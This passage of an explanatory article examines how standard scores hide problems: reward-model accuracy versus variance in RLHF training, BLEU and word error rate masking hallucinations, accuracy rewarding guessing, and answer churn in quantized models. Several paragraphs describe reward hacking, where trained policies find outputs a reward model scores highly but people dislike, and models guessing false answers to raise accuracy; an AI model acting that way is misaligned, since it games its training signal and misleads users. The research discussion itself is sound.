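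Multiplying the squeezed scores by *T* would undo the slowdown. But a reward model that uses the whole scale can also have low variance, if most of the scale separates an output the policy rarely writes from the others. Suppose there are three possible outputs, A, B and C, ordered from best to worst by true quality.

| Output | Probability | Score, model 1 | Score, model 2 | Initial gradient, model 1 | Initial gradient, model 2 |
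|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.495 | 1 | 1 | +0.0074 | +0.2475 |
| B | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0 | +0.0025 | −0.2475 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.0099 | 0 |

Model 1 has an accuracy of 100% and a variance of 0.0098. Model 2 ranks C above B, so its accuracy is 67%, but its variance is 0.2475. Training with model 2 immediately shifts probability from B to A, while training with model 1 shifts probability to both A and B from C, which the policy rarely produced to begin with. The gradient for A exceeds the gradient for B by 0.495 with model 2 and by 0.00495 with model 1.

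How much this matters depends on how much better A is than B, which accuracy doesn't measure. If A and B are equally good apart from a comma, model 1's scores are about right. But if B contains dangerous medical advice, the policy will keep giving that advice for much longer when trained with the more accurate reward model.

Rescaling doesn't remove the difference between the two models. Multiplying model 1's scores by five gives the models about the same variance, but the gap between A and B is then only 0.05, against 1 for model 2. Multiplying by 100 raises the gap to 1 but puts C 99 points below B. If the algorithm samples two outputs at a time and compares their scores, about one pair in 50 includes C, and such a pair affects the update roughly a hundred times as much as a pair of A and B, so the useful signal gets lost in the noise. Razin and colleagues similarly explain that noise may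 dominate a gradient estimated from samples when the variance is low, and that rescaling amplifies the noise too. Rescaling did not alter the trends in their preliminary experiments.

GRPO, a popular training algorithm, rescales rewards separately within each prompt's group of outputs. In the example, this would help whenever a group contained only A and B. But a gap of 0.01 between a real reward model's scores may just be error, and *Smooth Operator* (2026) warns that this rescaling can add significant noise when the rewards are weak.

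Model 2's wrong ordering is also risky, because if the policy almost never writes A on a prompt, training with model 2 would shift probability from B to C, the worst of the three.

### Experiments with real language models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on language models of up to about 3 billion parameters and reward models of up to 8 billion. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward because human ratings would have been expensive. They then trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth, with perfect accuracy and low variance, by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. They put all the reward models on a common scale and used each to train Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, an algorithm that compares a prompt's sampled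 outputs with one another.

The perfectly accurate reward model had a variance of 0.111 and raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. The reward model trained only on the policy's own outputs had a variance of 0.630 but ordered only 66% of pairs of those outputs correctly. After one epoch, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain when measured on the policy's own outputs and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

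These correlations come from about half a dozen reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlations for accuracy don't show that accurate reward models are usually worse. The correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was also weaker in three variations with the smaller Pythia-1B, where it was between 0.26 and 0.41.

In one comparison, training on an imperfect proxy raised the true reward faster over the first couple of epochs than training on the true reward itself. The true reward was ArmoRM's score, which had a variance of 0.256, and the proxy was less accurate but had a higher variance. The gap was larger in a variation with Pythia-1B. The advantage was temporary, because with longer training on a proxy the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

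Another set of experiments used four public reward models and several policies. The first row of the table gives each reward model's score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark. The other rows show how much each policy's true reward rose after two epochs.

| | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
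| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model for Llama-3.2-1B ranked third on RewardBench. With GRPO instead of RLOO, the top-ranked reward model gave Pythia-1B the smallest gain of the four, 0.067 compared with 0.131 for the best. So the right choice depends on the policy, as a third theorem in the paper predicts. But the benchmark was still useful, because its top-ranked model came first for all three larger policies, although the differences for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct are within the noise.

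High variance alone doesn't make a reward model good either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy but the lowest accuracy on the policies' own outputs. Training Llama-3.2-1B with it raised the RM-Gemma-2B score by 0.898 but the true reward by only 0.274.

### Why accuracy still matters

Theorem 2 assumes a tabular policy, so learning about one output has no effect on similar ones. In a real language model, training on one polite answer makes other polite answers more likely. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, averaged over every possible output, while the experiments sampled two outputs per prompt. The theorem proves that accuracy cannot guarantee fast training, but it does not establish how often training with an accurate reward model is slow.

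It also describes the early part of training, before reward hacking sets in and the policy finds outputs that the reward model scores highly but people wouldn't like. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the reward model's scores usually keep rising, while true quality rises for a while and then often falls. More accurate reward models are usually less prone to this. Razin and colleagues also found that policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less change from the original policy.

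Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-*N* sampling, where a system writes *N* outputs and returns the one with the highest score, without any training. A reward model with perfect accuracy always picks the best available output, however small the gaps between scores. But reward models that do equally well in best-of-*N* can give different results when used for training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly in best-of-*N*, but policies trained on two of them with PPO, another common algorithm, quickly got worse through reward hacking.

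### How well benchmarks predict the trained model

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favor of accuracy benchmarks. It is a harder successor to RewardBench in which a reward model must usually pick the one correct output out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average performance in best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. A developer choosing a reward model for that purpose can reasonably start with the highest-scoring ones.

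The benchmark gave only a rough signal for PPO training. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models. Low-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones if they came from the same model family as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts. Policy performance dropped significantly without that match, even with some of the top-scoring reward models. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than using the model itself.

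*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. Policies trained with similarly accurate reward models performed differently. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, predicted PPO results better than two earlier benchmarks, but its rank correlation with those results was only 0.37.

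*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two language models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, as reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between outputs. Their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. It then used each one to train a copy of the same policy, and the rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed across general tasks, science, coding and instruction following.

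Lai and colleagues trace the difference to reward models choosing the right answer for the wrong reasons. In their example, someone is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but only because that reply has bullet points. The choice counts as correct on a benchmark, yet a policy trained on the model's scores may learn to write bullet points instead of being kind. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

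When a reward model's choice counted as correct only if its reasons also matched the reference explanation, the score's correlation with the trained policy's performance was 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. The sample was small, though, and a single collapsed policy can dominate such a correlation. Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote most of the reference explanations and judged the matches.

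More accurate reward models can also produce worse policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing between two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but policies trained with the immediate judges wrote better stories in seven of eight matched settings. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training, while the policy trained with the immediate judge peaked at 961. These ratings came from a larger judge that also answers immediately, so it may share some of the immediate judges' preferences. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods.

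Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tried to improve the accuracy metric by weighting errors by the harm they do in training. In their theory, a wrong score usually does little damage if the policy almost never produces the output, or if the score is below the policy's starting average. Some errors even help, because a policy can get stuck on mediocre outputs that it already produces often, and scoring those too low pushes it towards better ones. For the same reason, partial credit for half-right answers can slow training when the policy produces far more of them than fully right ones.

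In experiments, accuracy measures that account for harm usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was weak in some cases. These measures also depend on which outputs the starting policy is likely to produce, so a developer has to recompute them for each new policy.

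## Hallucination behind steady scores in translation, transcription and question answering

A hallucination is output that is false or unsupported by the input, though it often reads as fluently as a correct answer. Translation, transcription and question answering each have a standard score that compares a system's output with a reference. In all three, researchers have found systems that score nearly the same but invent very different amounts of text.

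### How BLEU dilutes a bad translation

BLEU scores a set of translations by the word sequences they share with human reference translations. For each *n* from 1 to 4, the precision *p*ₙ is the share of the system's *n*-grams (sequences of *n* words) that also occur in the reference. BLEU clips the count, so a repeated *n*-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference sentence. If a system outputs "the the the the" and the reference contains "the" twice, only two of the four words count as matches.

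BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ *p*₂ *p*₃ *p*₄)^(1/4).

BP is 1 if the output's total length *c* is at least the reference's total length *r*. Otherwise it is exp(1 − *r*/*c*), which penalizes a system that raises its precision by translating only the easy words. Researchers usually multiply the final score by 100.

BLEU sums the matches and totals over the whole test set, which dilutes the effect of a few bad translations. Suppose 10 of 10,000 average translations turn into nonsense of the same length. The number of matches falls by 0.1% for every *n*, while the totals and the brevity penalty stay the same. Each precision therefore falls by 0.1%, and so does their geometric mean. A BLEU of 33.65 would drop by about 0.03, too little to notice.

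BLEU also has a floor for each sentence, because a translation that shares no words with the reference already gets no credit. Replacing ten garbled translations with ten fluent, invented threats of the same length would not change BLEU if neither set shared any words with the references.

### Corrupted training data and a steady BLEU

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, deliberately made translation models hallucinate. They took 160,000 German-English sentence pairs and added 21,000 bad pairs, in which the English had nothing to do with the German. They did this in four ways, trained a model on each mixture and compared each model with one trained on the clean data. They then checked the translations of 21 separate sentences by hand for hallucinations.

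| Bad pairs added | BLEU on the ordinary test set | Hallucinations on the 21 sentences | BLEU on the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | 0% | 20.59 |
| Unrelated random pairs, all different | 33.75 | 33% | 12.90 |
| 21 English sentences, each repeated with 1,000 different German ones | 33.26 | 43% | 12.82 |
| 21 German sentences, each repeated with 1,000 different English ones | 34.03 | 76% (repetitive output only) | 0.55 |
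| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | 33.89 | not reported | 0.39 |

The model with unrelated random pairs scored 0.1 BLEU points higher on the test set than the clean model, but it hallucinated on seven of the 21 sentences. One of those seven says in German that a situation is unpleasant and that "we" want to avoid it in future. The model translated it as "the us, in particular, is not alone". The model with repeated German sentences had the highest test BLEU of all, but on 16 of the 21 sentences it produced oscillating output, which repeats the same phrases.

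Raunak and colleagues measured BLEU and hallucination on different sentences. The ordinary test set came from the same collection as the 160,000 good pairs. The random bad pairs came from another collection, WMT, and the 21 sentences resembled them. So the test set probably had few sentences of the kind the model had learned to mistranslate, and BLEU did not reflect the hallucinations mainly because of the test data. When the researchers scored the 21 sentences against correct translations, BLEU fell from 20.59 to 12.90 with random pairs and to 0.55 with repeated German sentences.

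Adding the 21 sentences to the test set would not have helped much, because of averaging. In a test set of 7,000 sentences, losing all credit on 21 would lower BLEU by at most about 0.1 points.

The hallucination rates are rough, since seven out of 21 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 55%. The model with repeated German sentences was tested on the same 21 sentences it had been trained on 1,000 times with wrong translations, so the 76% shows how badly training can damage particular inputs, not how often the model would fail elsewhere. In the opposite direction, from English to German, random pairs again left BLEU slightly higher (28.61 against 28.33), and the model hallucinated on three of the 21 sentences.

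A fault like this can spread because developers use translation models to produce training data for other models. Raunak and colleagues had their models retranslate the original German training sentences and ran an automatic hallucination detector on the results. It flagged 120 translations by the clean model and 688 by the model trained with repeated English sentences, whose test BLEU was only 0.4 points lower.

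### Translation metrics that look for hallucinations

Models also hallucinate without any added noise. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, had a German-English model translate about 1.3 million clean sentences. Professional translators labelled 3,415 of the outputs, which the researchers had picked mostly because at least one detector flagged them. Even in this sample, 60% were correct and 294, or 9%, were hallucinations. One of the worst turned an invitation for guests to open the windows in their rooms and enjoy the view into praise for the friendly staff.

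One of the detectors was COMET-QE, a neural network trained to predict human quality ratings from the source and the translation alone. Such metrics are useful for systems in use, where there are no reference translations to compare with. COMET-QE was good at finding ordinary translation errors, but it missed almost all of the fully detached hallucinations, which have no connection to the source, and so failed to rank the worst outputs below milder errors. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest this is because such metrics are trained on human ratings of mostly decent translations, with few terrible ones.

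COMET, which also uses a reference translation, detected hallucinations much better. The translation model's own confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the words it generated, worked about as well as COMET and requires no extra computation.

COMET-QE was poor at distinguishing bad translations from very bad ones, but it was good at finding the best of several candidates. When the researchers generated ten alternatives for each of 200 suspicious translations and used COMET-QE to choose among them, the share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%.

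If the problem is a lack of terrible examples, one remedy is to add some to the training data. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *XCOMET*, trained a metric partly on artificial hallucinations, such as random sentences put in place of the real translation and phrases repeated up to ten times. They tested it on the same 3,415 labelled translations. The larger version of xCOMET had an AUC of 0.964 for fully detached hallucinations and 0.890 for hallucinations of all kinds, compared with 0.878 and 0.829 for a recent version of COMET. Without a reference, its AUC for hallucinations of all kinds was slightly higher (0.902), perhaps because invented text sometimes shares words with the reference and gets undeserved credit.

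Even when a metric detects hallucinations well, its average barely changes if they are rare. If xCOMET's score drops from 0.9 to 0 on 10 translations out of 10,000, the mean falls by 0.0009. The xCOMET paper cites an earlier count of five hallucinations in more than 100,000 translations by Microsoft's commercial system. At that rate, hallucinations lower BLEU by less than 0.002 points. For some language pairs the rate is well above 10%, which should be enough to lower an average noticeably.

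For rare hallucinations, a count of very low-scoring translations is more useful than a mean score, but someone has to check those translations. If five in every 100,000 translations are hallucinations, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,000 acceptable translations along with those five.

BLEU can reflect hallucinations when they are common, as in a study of sign-language translation. Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, tested four systems that turn videos of signed German weather forecasts into text. They sorted 642 outputs from each system by severity of hallucination, and all five metrics in this test, including BLEU, fell steadily as severity increased. The weakest system produced 177 full hallucinations and scored 14.8 on BLEU, while the strongest produced 24 and scored 28.2.

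A language model assigned the severity labels by comparing each output with the reference. The metrics make the same comparison, so some agreement was to be expected, and human labels would have been a harder test. A low BLEU score is not reliable evidence of hallucination. When Yazdani and colleagues told a language model only to paraphrase the strongest system's outputs, BLEU fell from 28.2 to 12.7.

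Newer metrics tolerate rewording but can score fluent inventions too highly. GEMBA asks a language model to rate a translation from 0 to 100. In one case, the forecast was that the weather would slowly calm down over the weekend, but the system's translation was that the winter weather would be calm and fairly dry. GEMBA gave this translation 65, and gave 85 to a more fluent paraphrase that kept the invention. No full hallucination scored above 50. As of 2025, it was still standard in sign-language translation to report BLEU and similar overlap scores, and Yazdani and colleagues recommend adding a neural or language-model metric.

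### Word error rate and invented speech

The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the transcript with a correct reference of *N* words and counts the substituted words *S*, the deleted words *D* and the inserted words *I*:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

Suppose someone says "He took the umbrella from the car and went home". One transcript inserts "you know I mean" after "umbrella". Another inserts "and killed two people" after "car". Each adds four words to a ten-word sentence, so both have a WER of 40%. If an update makes a recognizer insert the phrase about killing but also recover four words it used to miss elsewhere, its overall WER doesn't change.

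This happens with real recordings. *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, examined OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper on a dataset for aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025), by Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, reports that the study found an overall hallucination rate of 1%, and that 40% of the hallucinations contained violent or otherwise harmful content. At those rates, 1,000 recordings would contain ten hallucinations, four of them harmful. If each recording had 20 words and each hallucination added ten, WER would rise by only half a percentage point, and the harmful hallucinations would account for 0.2 points of that.

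Some researchers now report a hallucination rate beside WER. Atwany and colleagues ran a wide range of recognizers on up to 1,000 clips from each of several datasets and used GPT-4o mini, a language model, to compare every transcript with its reference. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) paid annotators to listen to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and mark any words in the output of seven recognizers that didn't correspond to a sound in the audio. The table shows the share of clips with a hallucination for some of the recognizers in each study.

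| Recordings | Recognizer | WER | Clips with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (Atwany and colleagues) | wav2vec2 | 43.4% | 6.2% |
| | SeamlessM4T large | 44.0% | 23.5% |
| | HuBERT | 21.3% | 2.4% |
| | Whisper large-v3 | 15.5% | 7.9% |
| Earnings calls (Barański and colleagues) | CrisperWhisper | 41.1% | 21.4% |
| | Parakeet | 42.9% | 33.7% |
| | Canary-1B | 48.5% | 33.6% |
| | Canary-1B-Flash | 110.5% | 30.4% |

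Wav2vec2 and SeamlessM4T have almost the same WER, but SeamlessM4T hallucinates nearly four times as often. Whisper has a lower WER than HuBERT and more than three times its hallucination rate, so someone who chose by WER would get more invented text. Canary-1B-Flash has more than twice the WER of Canary-1B with slightly fewer hallucinations. (WER can exceed 100% because a recognizer can insert more words than anyone spoke, and Canary-1B-Flash got stuck repeating phrases more often than the others did.)

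The earnings-call rates are far higher than in normal use because Barański and colleagues chose clips on which the recognizers disagreed most. But some hallucinations occurred in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, equivalent to one wrong word in 16. WER is still of some use for detecting hallucinations, as most of the text metrics in the study had an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 at that task.

WER and hallucination also tend to rise together when recordings are harder to transcribe. Atwany and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 2.2% and a hallucination rate of 0.3% on audiobooks, compared with 19.2% and 4.5% on medical conversations. A hospital that relied on the audiobook figures would underestimate both rates.

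WER is undefined on silence because *N* is zero. Test sets that contain only speech can't reveal a recognizer that writes sentences when nobody is talking. *AURA* (2026) tests recognizers on audio without speech, where any text counts as a hallucination, and reports WER separately on speech.

### How reliable hallucination rates are

Measured hallucination rates can also be wrong. In Atwany and colleagues' study, two human annotators agreed with each other on 71% of a sample of bad transcripts, while GPT-4o mini agreed with a human on 60%. Barański and colleagues later tested GPT-4o mini against their human labels for Whisper large-v3. It detected 63% of the hallucinations, but only 30% of the transcripts it flagged contained one. The two studies define hallucination somewhat differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. The exact rates in the conversation half of the table are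 therefore doubtful, although judging errors would have to be very uneven to produce the gap between 6.2% and 23.5% on their own.

Simple rules for detecting hallucinations can be much less accurate. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) checked an automatic flag that fires mainly when a transcript shares no four-word sequence with the reference. A language model using a strict definition of hallucination confirmed one of the 185 transcripts flagged from one speech recognizer and eight of the 116 flagged from another.

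Most of the false alarms were small errors in short sentences. In "fellow wrestlers also paid tribute to luna", one recognizer transcribed "paid" as "pay". A seven-word sentence has four four-word sequences, and all of them include the middle word, so this one wrong verb form removed every four-word match. The flag also missed an estimated four in five of the second recognizer's fluent inventions, though the estimate is very uncertain. Sayed and colleagues renamed their statistic from "hallucination rate" to "divergence rate".

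Studies also measure hallucination rates differently. *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (2026) divides hallucinated output by the length of the reference and notes that this can inflate the rate when a model writes long transcripts. Atwany and colleagues count clips that contain hallucinations, so a clip with one invented word counts as much as a clip with 50. Rates from the two methods aren't comparable.

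A hallucination rate doesn't show how severe the errors are, even when it is measured perfectly. It counts an invented "okay" and an invented killing equally, just as WER does with inserted words. In the earnings calls, ten stock phrases made up an average of 55% of each recognizer's hallucinations, and 83% of Parakeet's. The most common were "you", "thank you" and "okay". But when Barański and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade the hallucinations, it rated more than a quarter as severe even for the recognizers whose hallucinations were mostly minor. A court or hospital would need the rate broken down by severity.

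### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Accuracy, the standard score in question answering, treats a false, invented answer the same as an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this gives developers a reason to build models that guess. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero. A model that doesn't know 3,650 people's birthdays and names a random date for each will get about ten right and 3,640 wrong, and its accuracy will be higher than if it had abstained.

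Abstaining matters because some uncertainty is unavoidable. The paper proves a lower bound on errors for models fresh from pretraining, the stage in which they learn to imitate a large body of text. The clearest case is facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for doing so. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its scoring guide suggests that an "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

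On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made far more errors. SimpleQA sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many correct answers with as few incorrect ones as possible. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives all three rates for both models. The last two rows of the table follow from these rates.

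| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Incorrect | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct, as a share of attempted answers | 46% | 24% |
| Correct minus incorrect | −4 | −51 |

Even a small penalty for errors would reverse the ranking by accuracy. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses λ points, the models tie when 22 − 26λ = 24 − 75λ, which gives λ ≈ 0.04. Ranking o4-mini higher makes sense only if one more correct answer is worth more than avoiding about 25 false ones.

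*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a penalty with a stated confidence target *t*. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns one point, an "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* > *t*. At a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and at 90% it costs nine. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to *t* = 0. Some exams for people have long worked in a similar way, including earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE.

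Stating the target in the instructions lets one model adapt to uses that may call for more or less caution, and lets evaluators check whether it does. If the target is 90%, for instance, at least about 90% of the answers it gives should be correct. The figures in the table don't test this, because they don't show how either model would have behaved if its instructions had included a penalty.

The paper also argues that separate hallucination tests won't be enough while hundreds of other benchmarks reward guessing, and that the main benchmarks should change their scoring. The logic about incentives is sound, but the case rests on theory and a small survey of benchmarks. The paper reports no experiment in which changing the scoring led to a model that hallucinated less.

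A score that penalizes errors can still hide a change in hallucination. On a 100-question test that adds one point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, a model that gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20 scores 40. A model that gets 40 right and abstains on the other 60 also scores 40. If an update turned the second model into the first, users would get 20 false answers instead of none, but the score would stay the same. Reporting the correct, incorrect and abstention rates separately reveals the change. Any two of these rates are enough, since the three add up to 100%.

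## Compressed and retrained models whose quality score does not move

Gains and losses can also cancel out when a developer compresses or retrains a finished language model. Quantization, a common form of compression, stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory and computation. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of 16 values and is about a quarter the size of the original. Chat models that run on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, and the usual evidence for their quality is that their benchmark accuracy is close to the original's.

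### How gains and losses cancel

Suppose the original and the copy answer the same questions. Let *L* be the share that only the original gets right and *G* the share that only the copy gets right. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between their scores, so

net change in accuracy = *G* − *L*.

Churn is the share of questions whose answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, *G* + *L*. If the original gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and the copy loses 90 of those but gains 90 others, both have an accuracy of 70% and the churn is 18%. Equal accuracy puts only a loose limit on churn. In this example, churn could be as high as 60%, if the copy correctly answered all 300 questions the original got wrong and missed 300 that the original got right.

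In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) used the term "flips" for answers that change between right and wrong when a model is compressed. They quantized chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families in six ways and ran them on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy changed by at most two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one of the six methods, a mild 8-bit one, produced few flips. The count excludes questions where the quantized model gave a different wrong answer. Including them would raise the figures for multiple-choice tests by 20% to 40%.

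Perplexity, another standard check on compressed models, has the same weakness. It depends on the average log-probability a model gives to the words of a reference text, so if compression makes some words more likely and others less likely, the changes can cancel out. Dutta and colleagues point out that symmetric random noise in the log-probabilities leaves perplexity unchanged, however large the noise, while the text the model writes gets worse.

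Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how common this cancellation is in published results. The study collected question-by-question records for 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task, with models from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change of 2.2 points. The two models had the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 of the original's correct answers wrong but also answered 34 questions correctly that the original had missed.

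These records are not a representative sample of compressed models. Most come from copies that volunteers submitted to a public leaderboard in 2023, and the rest from a single vendor. Median churn was 4.8% for the vendor's newer copies and 13.7% for the volunteers' copies. The vendor's copies also had smaller net changes, by almost the same factor, so the ratio of churn to net change was about five in both groups.

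Singh also ran a controlled experiment with two popular 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to decide how to round the weights. On 1,000 maths word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.28% and the AWQ copy 73.70%, averaged over five draws of the sample text. Switching from the GPTQ copy to the AWQ copy would lose correct answers on 9.12% of the problems and gain them on 8.54%, a net loss of 0.58 points. Of eight such comparisons, gains and losses cancelled most completely in this one. In five of the eight, a different draw of the sample text changed which method scored higher.

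High churn with a small net change is not in itself evidence of damage, because changes that are equally likely to be gains or losses produce the same pattern. If 12% of the answers on a 200-question test change in this way, the net change will typically be about two points. On a 20,000-question test it would be about 0.2 points, making the ratio of churn to net change ten times as large. The ratio does show that a small net change is poor evidence that two models behave alike. Singh calculates that, with the churn in the GSM8K example, it would take about 2,730 problems to show that the two copies are equivalent within two points.

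### Why gains roughly match losses

Compression gains nearly as many right answers as it loses, even though a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones and a wrong answer has only one right option to change to. Dutta and colleagues explain this near balance by the model's margin, the difference in probability between its first and second choices. A small disturbance can swap the two only if the margin is small, and margins tend to be smaller on questions the model gets wrong.

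For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the average margin was 0.76 on right answers and 0.43 on wrong ones. A 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. If a model with these rates gets 60% of questions right, compression turns right answers wrong on 3.0% of all questions and changes wrong answers on another 5.3%. If a third to a half of those changed wrong answers become right, the model gains back 1.8% to 2.6% of all questions, which offsets most of the loss.

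*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) developed the account for single tokens, the words and word pieces that a model generates one at a time. The study used 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 open models. Each copy received the same preceding text as its original, and a flip occurred when the copy's most likely next token differed from the original's.

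Let *g* be the gap between the log-probabilities of the original's two most likely tokens. Compression shifts this gap, and those two tokens swap places only if the shift is downward and larger than *g*. In close cases, the shifts went down about as often as up. If ρ is the density of close cases, meaning the share of positions per unit of *g* near zero, then

flip rate ≈ ½ × ρ × average size of the shift.

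The factor of ½ is there because only downward shifts can cause a flip. With a density of 10% per unit and an average shift of 0.2, about 1% of tokens change. The number of flips therefore depends on both how many close calls a text contains and how much compression disturbs the model.

Felicio also looked for a statistic that predicts flips from published reports. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, came close to the flip rate without any adjustment. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. Reports more often give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which ranks copies of one model reliably on one set of texts but not across models and texts. In 11% of comparisons across models and texts, the copy with the lower KL divergence had more flips, compared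 with 1% for total variation.

Neither statistic measures how much the flips help or harm the model, so someone who looks only at flips can miss a failure that accuracy would catch. Felicio compared two methods of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B and found nearly the same flip rate for both, but one method lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### When flips matter

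Some flips are only noise. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with their 8-bit copies, which assign almost the same probabilities to ordinary text. The copies worded most of their replies differently. A language model judged whether each reply complied with a harmful request, and its verdict differed between the original and the copy on 3% to 10% of prompts. The changes went both ways, and the overall compliance rate did not shift significantly. A tiny disturbance can change an early word, which then changes the rest of the reply. One changed verdict is therefore weak evidence that compression did any harm.

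Accuracy may be enough if a user's task closely resembles the benchmark and only the total number of correct answers matters, as Dutta and colleagues acknowledge. Flips matter more when people depend on particular answers. Suppose a clinic checks a model's replies to 500 common questions, then installs a compressed copy. With 10% churn, about 50 of those checks no longer apply, even if the copy is just as accurate. Flips also matter when the losses are worse than the gains. If the copy gains ten correct answers about colds but loses ten about overdoses, its accuracy stays the same.

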